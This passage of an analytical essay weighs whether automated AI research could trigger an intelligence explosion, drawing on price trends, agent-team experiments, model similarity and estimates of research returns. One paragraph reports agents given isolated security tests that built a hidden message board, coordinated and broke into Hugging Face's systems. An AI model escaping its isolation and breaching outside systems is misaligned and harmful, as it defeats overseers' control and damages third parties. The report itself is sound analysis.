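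Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, describes a price drop much steeper than average. In January 2025, an AI developer's customer paid about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a set of very hard science questions. By mid-2026, the price had fallen to 0.04 cents, a factor of roughly 725 in under 18 months. At the average rate, it would have fallen by a factor of only about 40.

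Other measures show a much slower fall in prices. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a quality-adjusted price index of more than 3,000 models from 86 providers fell by a little more than half in a year. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because newer models "reason" at length before answering, and their token use rose faster than token prices fell. The index is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding those whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changed the yearly decline by two thirds of its original value.

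These findings can all be right, because Emberson and Roodman track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed standard, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. A developer that needs a fixed standard of work can run many more workers each year. A developer that always uses its best model and gives it as much reasoning time as helps may get better workers without being able to run more of them.

Chan and colleagues write that once AI systems do all AI research, efficiency gains at the current pace would expand the digital workforce a hundredfold in months or years, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They base the seven decades on Bloom and colleagues, who report a smaller, 23-fold increase in US research effort. On either figure, the human workforce grew by only a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues take their low and high estimates of AI's efficiency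 gains from an earlier Epoch AI study, which found that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level.

| Measure | Growth per year | Time for a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| US researchers, as given by Chan and colleagues | 7% | 70 years |
| Quality-adjusted prices, Zhu | 2.1 times | 6.3 years |
| Slowest price fall, Epoch AI | 9 times | 2.1 years |
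| Cheapest way to reach a score, Emberson and Roodman | 13 times | 1.8 years |
| AI population including new chips, Forethought | 25 times | 1.4 years |
| Fastest price fall, Epoch AI | 900 times | 8 months |

The table treats a fall in price as an equal rise in the number of workers, except in the first and fifth rows. The rise would be smaller with a fixed stock of chips, because part of the fall in price comes from better hardware. Even the slowest AI rate is about ten times the growth rate of human researchers, but it is far from certain that any of these rates would last long enough to produce a hundredfold increase.

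### Chiang's talent pool

Chiang accepts that digital people could in principle replace human inventors, and asks how many it would take. Only about one person in several thousand can get a PhD in physics, so a developer might have to create several thousand digital people to get one physicist. Chiang argues that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed the combined populations of the United States and Europe to find its scientists. Matching the inventiveness of all humanity might therefore take close to eight billion digital people, which he thinks would probably cost too much.

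This treats each digital worker as a separate draw from a population, although one suitable mind can be copied. Suppose a laboratory wants 1,000 physicists, and one mind in 5,000 is suitable. If it hires people, it needs a population of 5 million to draw on. With digital minds, it would need about 5,000 attempts to find the first physicist and could then make 999 copies. In practice, developers train one model on the writings of physicists and everyone else, and improve it at the tasks they care about, rather than searching through thousands of random minds.

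Digital researchers could also be copied without copying everyone who doesn't do research. UNESCO counted the equivalent of nearly nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, about one for every 900 people. A year ago, Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI alone was 7 million digital workers. Even Chiang's figure of eight billion may be within reach, since Li and Bye's cheaper agents could match the hours of that many workers, although they would not be as capable as people at everything.

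The choice of whom to copy could matter more than the number of copies. Forethought notes that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. If a field had 10,000 researchers, of whom 100 each produced a hundred times as much as the others, replacing all 10,000 with copies of the top 100 would increase the field's output about 50 times, assuming the copies' work added up as different people's work does. But Chan and colleagues point out that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If the best available model is only as good as a mediocre researcher, knowing that millions of copies can be run is little help in predicting how many discoveries they will make.

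Copying the best worker requires knowing who that is, which is easier for familiar work than for discoveries. Chiang gives the example of James Watson and Francis Crick, who published the structure of DNA in 1953. Both remained active for decades, but he writes that other people made all the later breakthroughs in DNA research, so digital versions of the pair running at a hundred times normal speed would probably have achieved less than the world's molecular biologists did.

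That is unfair to Crick, who in 1961 helped to show that cells read the genetic code three letters at a time. Chiang also mentions DNA sequencing and the polymerase chain reaction, which copies stretches of DNA. A developer choosing whom to copy in 1960 might well have chosen Frederick Sanger, one of the inventors of DNA sequencing, because he had already won a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of insulin. Kary Mullis, who invented the polymerase chain reaction, was a chemist at a biotechnology company with no comparable record, and few people would have picked him in advance.

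So Chiang's argument still applies to discoveries like Mullis's, where variety matters more than numbers. Suppose each kind of mind has a 1% chance of seeing the answer to some problem, independently of the others. With a hundred kinds of mind, the chance that at least one sees it is 63%. With a million copies that all think alike, the chance is still only 1%.

Copies of a model don't all think alike, since a developer can give them different instructions and reading, and language models choose their words partly at random. A developer can also adjust a trained model into many variants at a small fraction of the cost of training a new one, and copy any that succeed. This might supply enough variety with far fewer than eight billion different minds. But variants of one model share most of their training, and may share its blind spots. To get a mind that differs more deeply, the developer might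 have to pay for another training run that uses different data or a different method.

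## Whether many copies can work like many people

Chiang's example of Watson and Crick undersells Crick, but sped-up copies of two researchers might still achieve less than a whole field of people, for any of three reasons:

1. Some work has to happen in order. The polymerase chain reaction depends on an enzyme that builds DNA, and nobody had found one until Arthur Kornberg's laboratory did so in 1956. In 1953, even the fastest thinker would have had to start with experiments like Kornberg's.
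2. Copies may duplicate each other's effort. If they all read the same papers and choose the same project, a hundred of them do the work of one.
3. Copies may have too little variety of ideas. A manager could give each copy a different project and still find that none of them would think of what Kary Mullis thought of.

Faster thinking helps with work whose steps must be done in order, and better management reduces duplicated work, but neither gives the copies a way of thinking that they all lack.

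### Larger teams and faster researchers

Predicting where a billiard ball will be after its fiftieth collision requires working out the first 49 in order, so a group of people can't divide up the collisions and work on them at the same time. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that mathematical reasoning and physical simulation also contain "inherently serial" problems, which no amount of parallel computing can speed up much.

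Some research consists of steps that must be done in order and can take years. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, an online post asking for ways around this problem, takes two examples from the AI researcher Nate Soares: Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Einstein worked on his theory from 1907 to 1915, and eight Einsteins probably could not have finished it in one year. But he spent part of that time learning nineteenth-century geometry, which a language model would have known from the start, so such work may not need as long as it took humans.

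Having ten times as many researchers therefore doesn't have the same effect as having one researcher who works ten times faster. Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days. Others could share 80 days of the work, but the remaining 20 must be done in order. The last column assumes that 10 of those 20 days are spent waiting for an experiment.

| Who does the work | Days if it is all thinking | Days if 10 are waiting |
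|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 100 | 100 |
| Ten researchers | 28 | 28 |
| A thousand researchers | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| One researcher, ten times as fast | 10 | 19 |
| Ten researchers, each ten times as fast | 2.8 | 11.8 |

Real teams also spend time on coordination. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which agents can share 80% of the work but lose a fifth of their shared effort to coordination. Eight agents finish 3.1 times as fast as one, and sixteen finish 3.8 times as fast. Adding more agents can never make the review more than five times as fast.

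### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

*The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* builds this problem into growth theory. Philip Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, summarises the paper in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He starts from a difference between production and research. Two identical robot factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams doing identical research produce the same blueprint twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

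The usual idea production function allows for this through the exponent λ. But the equation applies the same rule to any number of researchers, so enough of them could achieve any rate of progress. Trammell finds that implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, so the factory could use more engineers.

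Trammell calls anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time "parallelization technology". Effective research effort is then the number of researchers available or the number this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a software-driven loop has a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of digital researchers. Suppose also that λ is 1 and β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. At the start, every researcher is useful. Once the software is 16 times as efficient, there are 16 times as many researchers, and the same percentage improvement takes four times as much effort.

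| How fast the ceiling on useful researchers rises | Useful researchers | Growth rate of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the number of researchers | 16 times as many | 4 times the original |
| More slowly | 8 times as many | 2 times the original |
| Just fast enough to offset harder ideas | 4 times as many | Same as the original |

In the top row, the explosion happens as in the usual model. In the middle row, it still happens, but more slowly. In the bottom row, efficiency keeps growing exponentially, but at a constant rate. If the ceiling rose more slowly than that, progress would slow, even with 16 times as many researchers running.

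The usual evidence for an explosion, that AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it, is therefore not enough. Researchers would also have to measure how fast the ceiling rises, which Trammell says they have barely studied. Forethought describes a milder version of the same problem, in which a growing AI workforce takes the easily divided tasks first, leaving less for each additional worker to do.

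Trammell doesn't conclude that an explosion is unlikely, and suspects that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than difficulty putting them to work. Digital workers might also cause a large one-time rise in the ceiling, since a new copy can read the others' code and results without years of training. Copies can coordinate even when nobody wants them to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents security tests to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

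### Copying one gifted researcher

A thought experiment from an online discussion of the singularity compares copying with hiring. Ava is a talented machine-learning researcher at a leading company, which can either make more copies of Ava or hire the same number of people. The copies bring no new ideas or training, but they can retrain and change direction, as engineers often do. New employees bring different backgrounds, but the company has already hired the best candidates it could find, so each new hire is likely to be less able.

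The sceptic in the exchange accepted that a few copies of Ava would add to output roughly in proportion to their number, but argued that a large company staffed entirely by copies would entrench all of Ava's blind spots, with nobody there to disagree.

Both sides could be right, but for different numbers of copies. Suppose a field has 100 good ideas waiting to be found, and Ava's way of thinking could lead to 60 of them. Early on, almost any copy of Ava is worth more than an average newcomer. Once the copies have found those 60, another 10,000 copies add nothing, while a mediocre researcher who thinks differently might find a sixty-first. How soon extra copies of an AI model stop helping depends on how differently they can be made to think.

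### How alike language models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where identical texts get 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

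For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this is far too easy a standard, because any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Neither study asked people the same questions, and many people might also have chosen a river.

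Models' shared mistakes matter more to research than their shared metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models have more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

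*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, found questions in open-ended mathematics, coding and science that every model got wrong, so no method of voting or choosing among the models can answer them. These questions were 2.5 to 8.3 times as common as the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. When the same science questions came with a list of possible answers, almost all of them were answered correctly by at least one model. A model can get a multiple-choice question right with a lucky guess, but a researcher looking for a new idea has no list of answers to guess from.

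The most direct evidence about research comes from Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They had AI systems generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, each starting from a handful of recent papers, and measured how far apart the ideas were. On average, the AI ideas were 7.5% closer together than human papers from the same areas, and they were closer together in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. The most capable of the five models, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range. Ideas from two different models were further apart than AI ideas overall, but this closed only about a third of the gap with human papers.

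A gap of 7.5% seems modest, given that the human papers came from many authors with different training. But an average distance can hide repetition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that a thousand ideas might each look new compared with published work and still follow a few templates. Tang and Yang also found that the AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did. That comparison is less fair, because a human paper can cite an earlier one in passing and be about something else.

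### Teams of agents against single agents

A group of agents uses more computing power than one agent, so a fair test gives both the same amount. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in 260 set-ups in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate questions, the best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In a game that requires planning a sequence of steps, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time, because there was little left to gain and coordination still added overhead.

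*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams on questions that require several facts in a row, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Given the same number of tokens to think with, a single agent did as well as a team or better, except when the budget was too small for any real reasoning. One reason, from information theory, is that a summary passed between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full text does. But this favors a single agent only if it makes good use of everything it reads. Language models lose track of details in long texts, and a team that divides up the reading can then catch up.

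On longer tasks, teams do better. Trammell had proposed giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time. Four months later, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported a similar experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They used 12 automatically scored tasks, from speeding up small programs to writing formal proofs, and let each agent work for 12 hours. They compared 100 agents working alone, ten teams of ten, and one team of 100. Agents could post notes for their teammates, and only the best result from each setup counted.

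The ten small teams beat the 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat the single large team on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran one. On two of those four, the large team did worse than the best of the 100 separate agents.

The reason is partly statistical. If results follow a bell curve, the best of 10 independent attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, so each extra attempt soon adds very little. Working together raises the quality of the typical attempt, but one big team makes only one attempt, however many agents it has. Several small teams get some of the benefits of both collaboration and repeated attempts, much as partly separated groups of people did best in the experiment with the imaginary virus.

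Extra time alone also helped surprisingly little. On a machine-learning task, one agent's average score rose from 52.0 after 6 hours to 52.7 after 12. Two agents sharing notes for 6 hours used the same number of agent-hours and did clearly better. This complicates the case that faster thinking would speed up research, because a researcher who is stuck doesn't benefit much from thinking faster.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause of this loss of variety. As agents build up a record of past attempts, they make smaller and smaller changes, whether they work alone, in parallel or as a team. The researchers countered this by deleting everything except the best solution so far and restarting the agents from there. A team of four that had stalled on a programming contest problem gained 1.4% when it carried on and 9.2% when it restarted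 this way, at about 60% of the cost. Deleting the record can therefore restore some variety even in a single agent's work.

The best way to organise a team is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that putting one agent in charge made teams worse, but Kim and colleagues found that a central coordinator stopped many errors from spreading. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents with shared experience and specialised roles produced programs that ran 1.9 to 27.5% faster than those from agents working independently. They also did better than agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles. In *AutoScientists* (2026), the effect of using 2, 4, 9 or 14 agents depended on the task. When one team had four chips for its experiments instead of one, each experiment finished only 2.18 times as fast.

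Nearly all of these tasks came with an automatic score or a known answer. In much of science, someone would have to judge which of the ten teams had the best idea, and models that share blind spots might all pick the wrong one.

### Intelligence as a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*) that the next leap in intelligence would come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and that people have been picturing the wrong kind of explosion. They write that earlier leaps came from new ways of living and working together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions hold more knowledge than any member. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for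 the economy. Language models, trained on the written record of all this, would extend the series.

As evidence from AI, Evans and colleagues cite their earlier finding that models which reason at length switch between perspectives that question and correct one another, as if debating with themselves. This behaviour increased even though developers rewarded the models only for right answers, and encouraging more of it improved accuracy on hard problems.

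This is the collective brain argument again, but it reaches the opposite conclusion to Chiang's. If intelligence is social and AI agents can form societies, the need for many minds is no obstacle to an explosion. Evans and colleagues are persuasive that the organisation of agents deserves as much attention as the agents, and the experiments with teams support them. But the debates inside a single model also suggest that one system can supply some of the disagreement that used to require several people. And Good's argument doesn't depend on a solitary machine, since a company's society of copies could design its successors with few people involved.

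Simulated societies have so far brought small gains in originality. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated science, describes VirSci, a virtual scientific community whose ideas scored 5.24 for novelty, against 4.94 for a single agent. Its best arrangement had only eight members.

### Large agent teams in mathematics

In 2026 several teams of agents worked on major problems in mathematics. Anthropic and Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, each used a team to turn an existing proof into a formal one, which spells out every step in a language that a computer can check.

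Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor at a crucial point. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete formal proof in 11 days. Writing a formal proof means filling in the detail that mathematicians leave out, and people had found the underlying proof decades earlier.

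The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries. Roughly a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, which is about 15,000 pages long, over half a century. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced a formal version that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, produced in 24 days, or more than 600 pages a day. A team led by Georges Gonthier took six years, finishing in 2012, to formalise one 255-page part of the same proof. Axiom Math adds that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so the agents did more than translate the proof.

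Copies are unusually well suited to work like this. A long proof consists of many smaller results, each stated exactly. Much less of the work has to happen in order, because one agent can assume result 399 and prove result 400 while another is still proving 399. A coordinator can prevent duplication by giving every agent a different result, and the computer rejects mistakes even if all the agents are prone to make them. People had already supplied the variety of ideas. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the largest gain from teamwork also came on a formal proof, where the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8.

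Finding a new proof is harder to divide up, because nobody knows in advance which smaller results it will need. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up" and reach infinite speed. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. By the same account, about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent running nonstop.

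People had supplied the exact question and decades of research on how a flow might blow up. Live Science and the KDnuggets article *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report a dispute over whether people also supplied the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that what Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof that a fluid can blow up without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) that AI helped them a great deal.

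If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out other researchers' plan very quickly. If OpenAI is right, many similar agents may have found a route that generations of mathematicians had missed, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that copies lack the variety for major discoveries. But OpenAI's denial doesn't settle how much its own staff suggested to the agents. In both cases, thousands of agents worked on one hard problem and reached a correct answer in less than four days, but it's unclear from the total of 10,000 how many were useful. A thousand agents might have taken ten times as long or hardly any longer, and applying Trammell's model requires measuring that difference.

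## When AI research would speed itself up

Ten thousand agents can find a proof in days without making AI improve any faster the following year. AI progress speeds up only if the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the idea production function makes this condition exact.

### From the equation to a threshold

1. In Jones's equation, technology (A) improves at the rate δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is research effort. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ ÷ A^β.
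2. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that digital workers do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many workers, so L = k × A, where k is a constant.
3. With k × A in place of L, the growth rate becomes δ × k^λ × A^(λ−β).
4. If λ is larger than β, growth gets faster as A rises. If λ is smaller, growth gets slower, and if they are equal, it stays the same.

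The returns to research effort, r, equal λ ÷ β. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. So progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1.

Suppose researchers never duplicate each other's work, so λ is 1, and r is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the number of digital workers doubles too, but the next doubling takes about 1.8 times as much work as the last. Twice as many workers finish it in about 89% of the time the last one took, so progress is about 12% faster.

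| r | Work for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time it takes twice as many workers | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 119% | never |
| 1 | 2 times | 100% | never |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 89% | 20 |
| 1.9 | 1.4 times | 72% | 7 |

Seven doublings make software 128 times as efficient, but 20 make it about a million times as efficient. Because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what a given chip can do, an r of 1.2 might never last long enough to make progress ten times as fast. An r only just above 1 leads to a singularity in theory, but the speedup might be hard to notice.

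An r below 1 doesn't rule out a period of much faster progress either. The table leaves out the moment of automation, when a company might go from thousands of human researchers to millions of digital ones. Suppose this makes progress ten times as fast overnight, and r is 0.8. Progress starts to slow at once, but it only returns to its old pace after efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. If efficiency had been doubling every four and a half months before automation, that rise takes about two years, instead of the five it would have taken at the old pace.

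### Estimating r from history

Nobody can observe a fully automated AI laboratory yet, so economists estimate r from research done by people. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady rates, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, r is 2.

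The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found is compatible with a high r. Over some forty years, the density of computer chips doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which puts r at about 5. Chip research caused no explosion because chip design still needs a great deal of human work, so the extra computing power did not add researchers in proportion.

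Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, brings together estimates for several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
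| Satisfiability solvers (programs that check whether logical statements can all be true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the least weight to the last figure, which comes from dividing a typical 28% yearly gain in algorithms by the 7% yearly growth in American programmers and computer science graduates. They give more weight to image recognition, where the range is 0.8 to 2.4. Then they adjust for what such figures leave out. Better ways of prompting a trained model or connecting it to tools might double r, and so might new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more and more chips for experiments, and a software-driven explosion would have to happen without that growth.

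These adjustments are as large as the differences between the fields, and none of them was measured. The final range extends well above and below 1, so it only weakly supports either side.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r again in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, using publications as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, and its range, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one of the three entirely above 1. The range for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

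Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, conclude that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they call the data limited and the model stylised. They calculate from the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates that full automation would make progress ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

That calculation uses a λ of 1.40, well above the 1 that stands for no duplicated effort. The value of r fixes whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how quickly. The table keeps r at 1.39, the ratio of Chan and colleagues' averages, keeps their starting point of one doubling in four and a half months, and changes only λ:

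| λ | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 44 |

Copies of a model can be very alike, so an automated laboratory could well belong in the bottom row. Even with a favourable r, a tenfold speed-up would then take more than three and a half years, unless something else, such as the sudden growth of the workforce at the start, brought it about sooner.

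### How weak the data are

Existing estimates of r for AI measure how much less computation it takes to train a model of a given ability, but the size of a digital workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. Suppose a better method lets a model do the same job at half the size. Each copy then takes half as much computation to run, but training takes only a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs fewer examples. If all progress were of this kind, training efficiency would grow twice as fast as running efficiency, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 would fall to 0.95 when applied to running more researchers. Forethought expects the two kinds of efficiency to grow at similar rates overall, because other methods reduce only the computation needed to run a trained model. However, training efficiency can also be used to make each digital researcher more capable instead of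 adding more of them, and no one knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth.

Growth in computing power causes a second difficulty. Chan and colleagues point out that some inventions bring most of their gains in very large training runs. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If researchers would not have made those gains without more chips, some of the progress attributed to them in historical data came partly from hardware, and r would be lower once the stock of chips stopped growing.

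It is also unclear which researchers to count. Language models use techniques from image recognition, so counting only language researchers leaves out some of the people responsible, while counting everyone in AI includes many who contributed nothing. Leaving people out biases r only if their number grew at a different rate from the number of people counted. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

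Ho and Whitfill also tried another measure, based on OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, that counts both computing power and staff as inputs to research. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96, which is below the threshold of 1, while all three of their central estimates are above it. They think more analysis of such data would settle little and experiments would do more. For example, a laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find.

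Economists would have to extrapolate far beyond even perfect historical data. They have tested the idea production function on research effort that grew by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that effort many times over in a year or two.

### Cheaper to run and able to do more

Another weakness is the equation's own assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and replaces the single pool of researchers with a range of research tasks.

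AI can do some of these tasks, and the rest still need people. AI can improve in two ways. It can use less computing power per task, so the same chips do more of the work it can already do, or it can become able to do more kinds of task. Tadepalli calls the first efficiency and the second capability, and shows that a software-driven explosion needs both.

Progress cannot keep accelerating if AI only gets cheaper, because the tasks that need people would limit it. A company could have a billion digital programmers and still wait for its few human experts to choose which projects to pursue. Progress also cannot keep accelerating if AI only becomes able to do more tasks, because the company would have to spread the same number of digital workers across more of them.

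Each kind of improvement therefore has its own r, and both have to be above 1:

- **Running cost:** growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort
- **Range of tasks:** rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

The parameter σ measures how far the tasks can substitute for one another, and at zero they are pure complements. In that case, if the share of tasks that need people halves, the same experts can give each remaining task twice as much attention, and the upper limit on the company's research doubles. At 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the same change raises the limit almost sixfold. The gain grows as σ approaches 1, which makes the second condition easier to meet.

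Tadepalli estimates the first r by dividing the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient (0.92) by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies (0.86, or 2.4 times as many people each year). The 0.92 is an average of four estimates, with half the weight on the first. The last column shows the r that each estimate would give on its own.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
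|---|---|---|
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on hard science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Training language models | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

The first row comes from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, and is much lower than the price falls of tenfold or more a year that other studies report. Three of the rows roughly agree, and the fourth is a tenth as large. Researchers produced the fourth estimate by retraining older kinds of model with and without particular inventions. They attributed most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 to changes whose benefit grows with computing power, and everything else gave a gain of only 2.6 times over those 11 years. Chan and colleagues raise the same problem about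 the transformer. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips would fail by a wide margin if it could draw only on gains that don't depend on computing power. But even without more chips, researchers might find further methods that suit the large computers they already have, so 0.10 is probably too pessimistic.

The second r is harder to estimate, because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli works it out indirectly:

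1. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days.
2. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth, and more computing power for the rest.
3. Long tasks make up a steadily shrinking share of research work. Given how the lengths of METR's tasks are distributed, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people.
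4. Combining these with the growth in staff and a σ of 0.61 gives an r of 3.45.

The central estimates are 1.07 for running cost (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the range of tasks (0.60 to 8.22). At these values, when cumulative research effort doubles, the cost of running AI falls by a factor of 2.1, barely more than the required factor of two, while the ceiling set by human-only tasks rises about elevenfold.

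The third step in Tadepalli's estimate of 3.45 for r uses only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. When the calculation includes all tasks over one hour, AI takes over only about 30% of the remaining work with each doubling of the time horizon, and r falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which deciding what to work on lacks. People may still make those decisions long after AI can complete a month-long project that someone has specified, so length may not be the right measure of which tasks AI will take over last.

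To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, and progress explodes | 49% |
| Only the range of tasks grows fast enough | 37% |
| Only running cost falls fast enough | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of input combinations that lead to an explosion when the inputs vary across the published evidence. It is not the probability of an explosion, as Tadepalli says, and it depends on choices such as giving the fourth efficiency estimate a sixth of the weight. Leaving that estimate out and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the central r for running cost from 1.07 to about 1.26.

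Running cost is the largest source of uncertainty because its r is almost exactly at the threshold, so a small error changes the outcome. The r for the range of tasks can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still be above 1. An explosion never happens in the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, but it happens in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of these gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

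"Running cost" here covers more than electricity. Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency when an AI system does a familiar task better at the same price. An AI system with far better judgement than any human researcher would therefore count as very efficient at choosing projects. Published measures of efficiency would mostly miss such gains, because they track the cost of reaching a score that an earlier AI model reached. Tadepalli's model also leaves out chips for experiments, and including them would make an explosion harder. It assumes that AI never takes over the last human task.

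### How often the gains return to research

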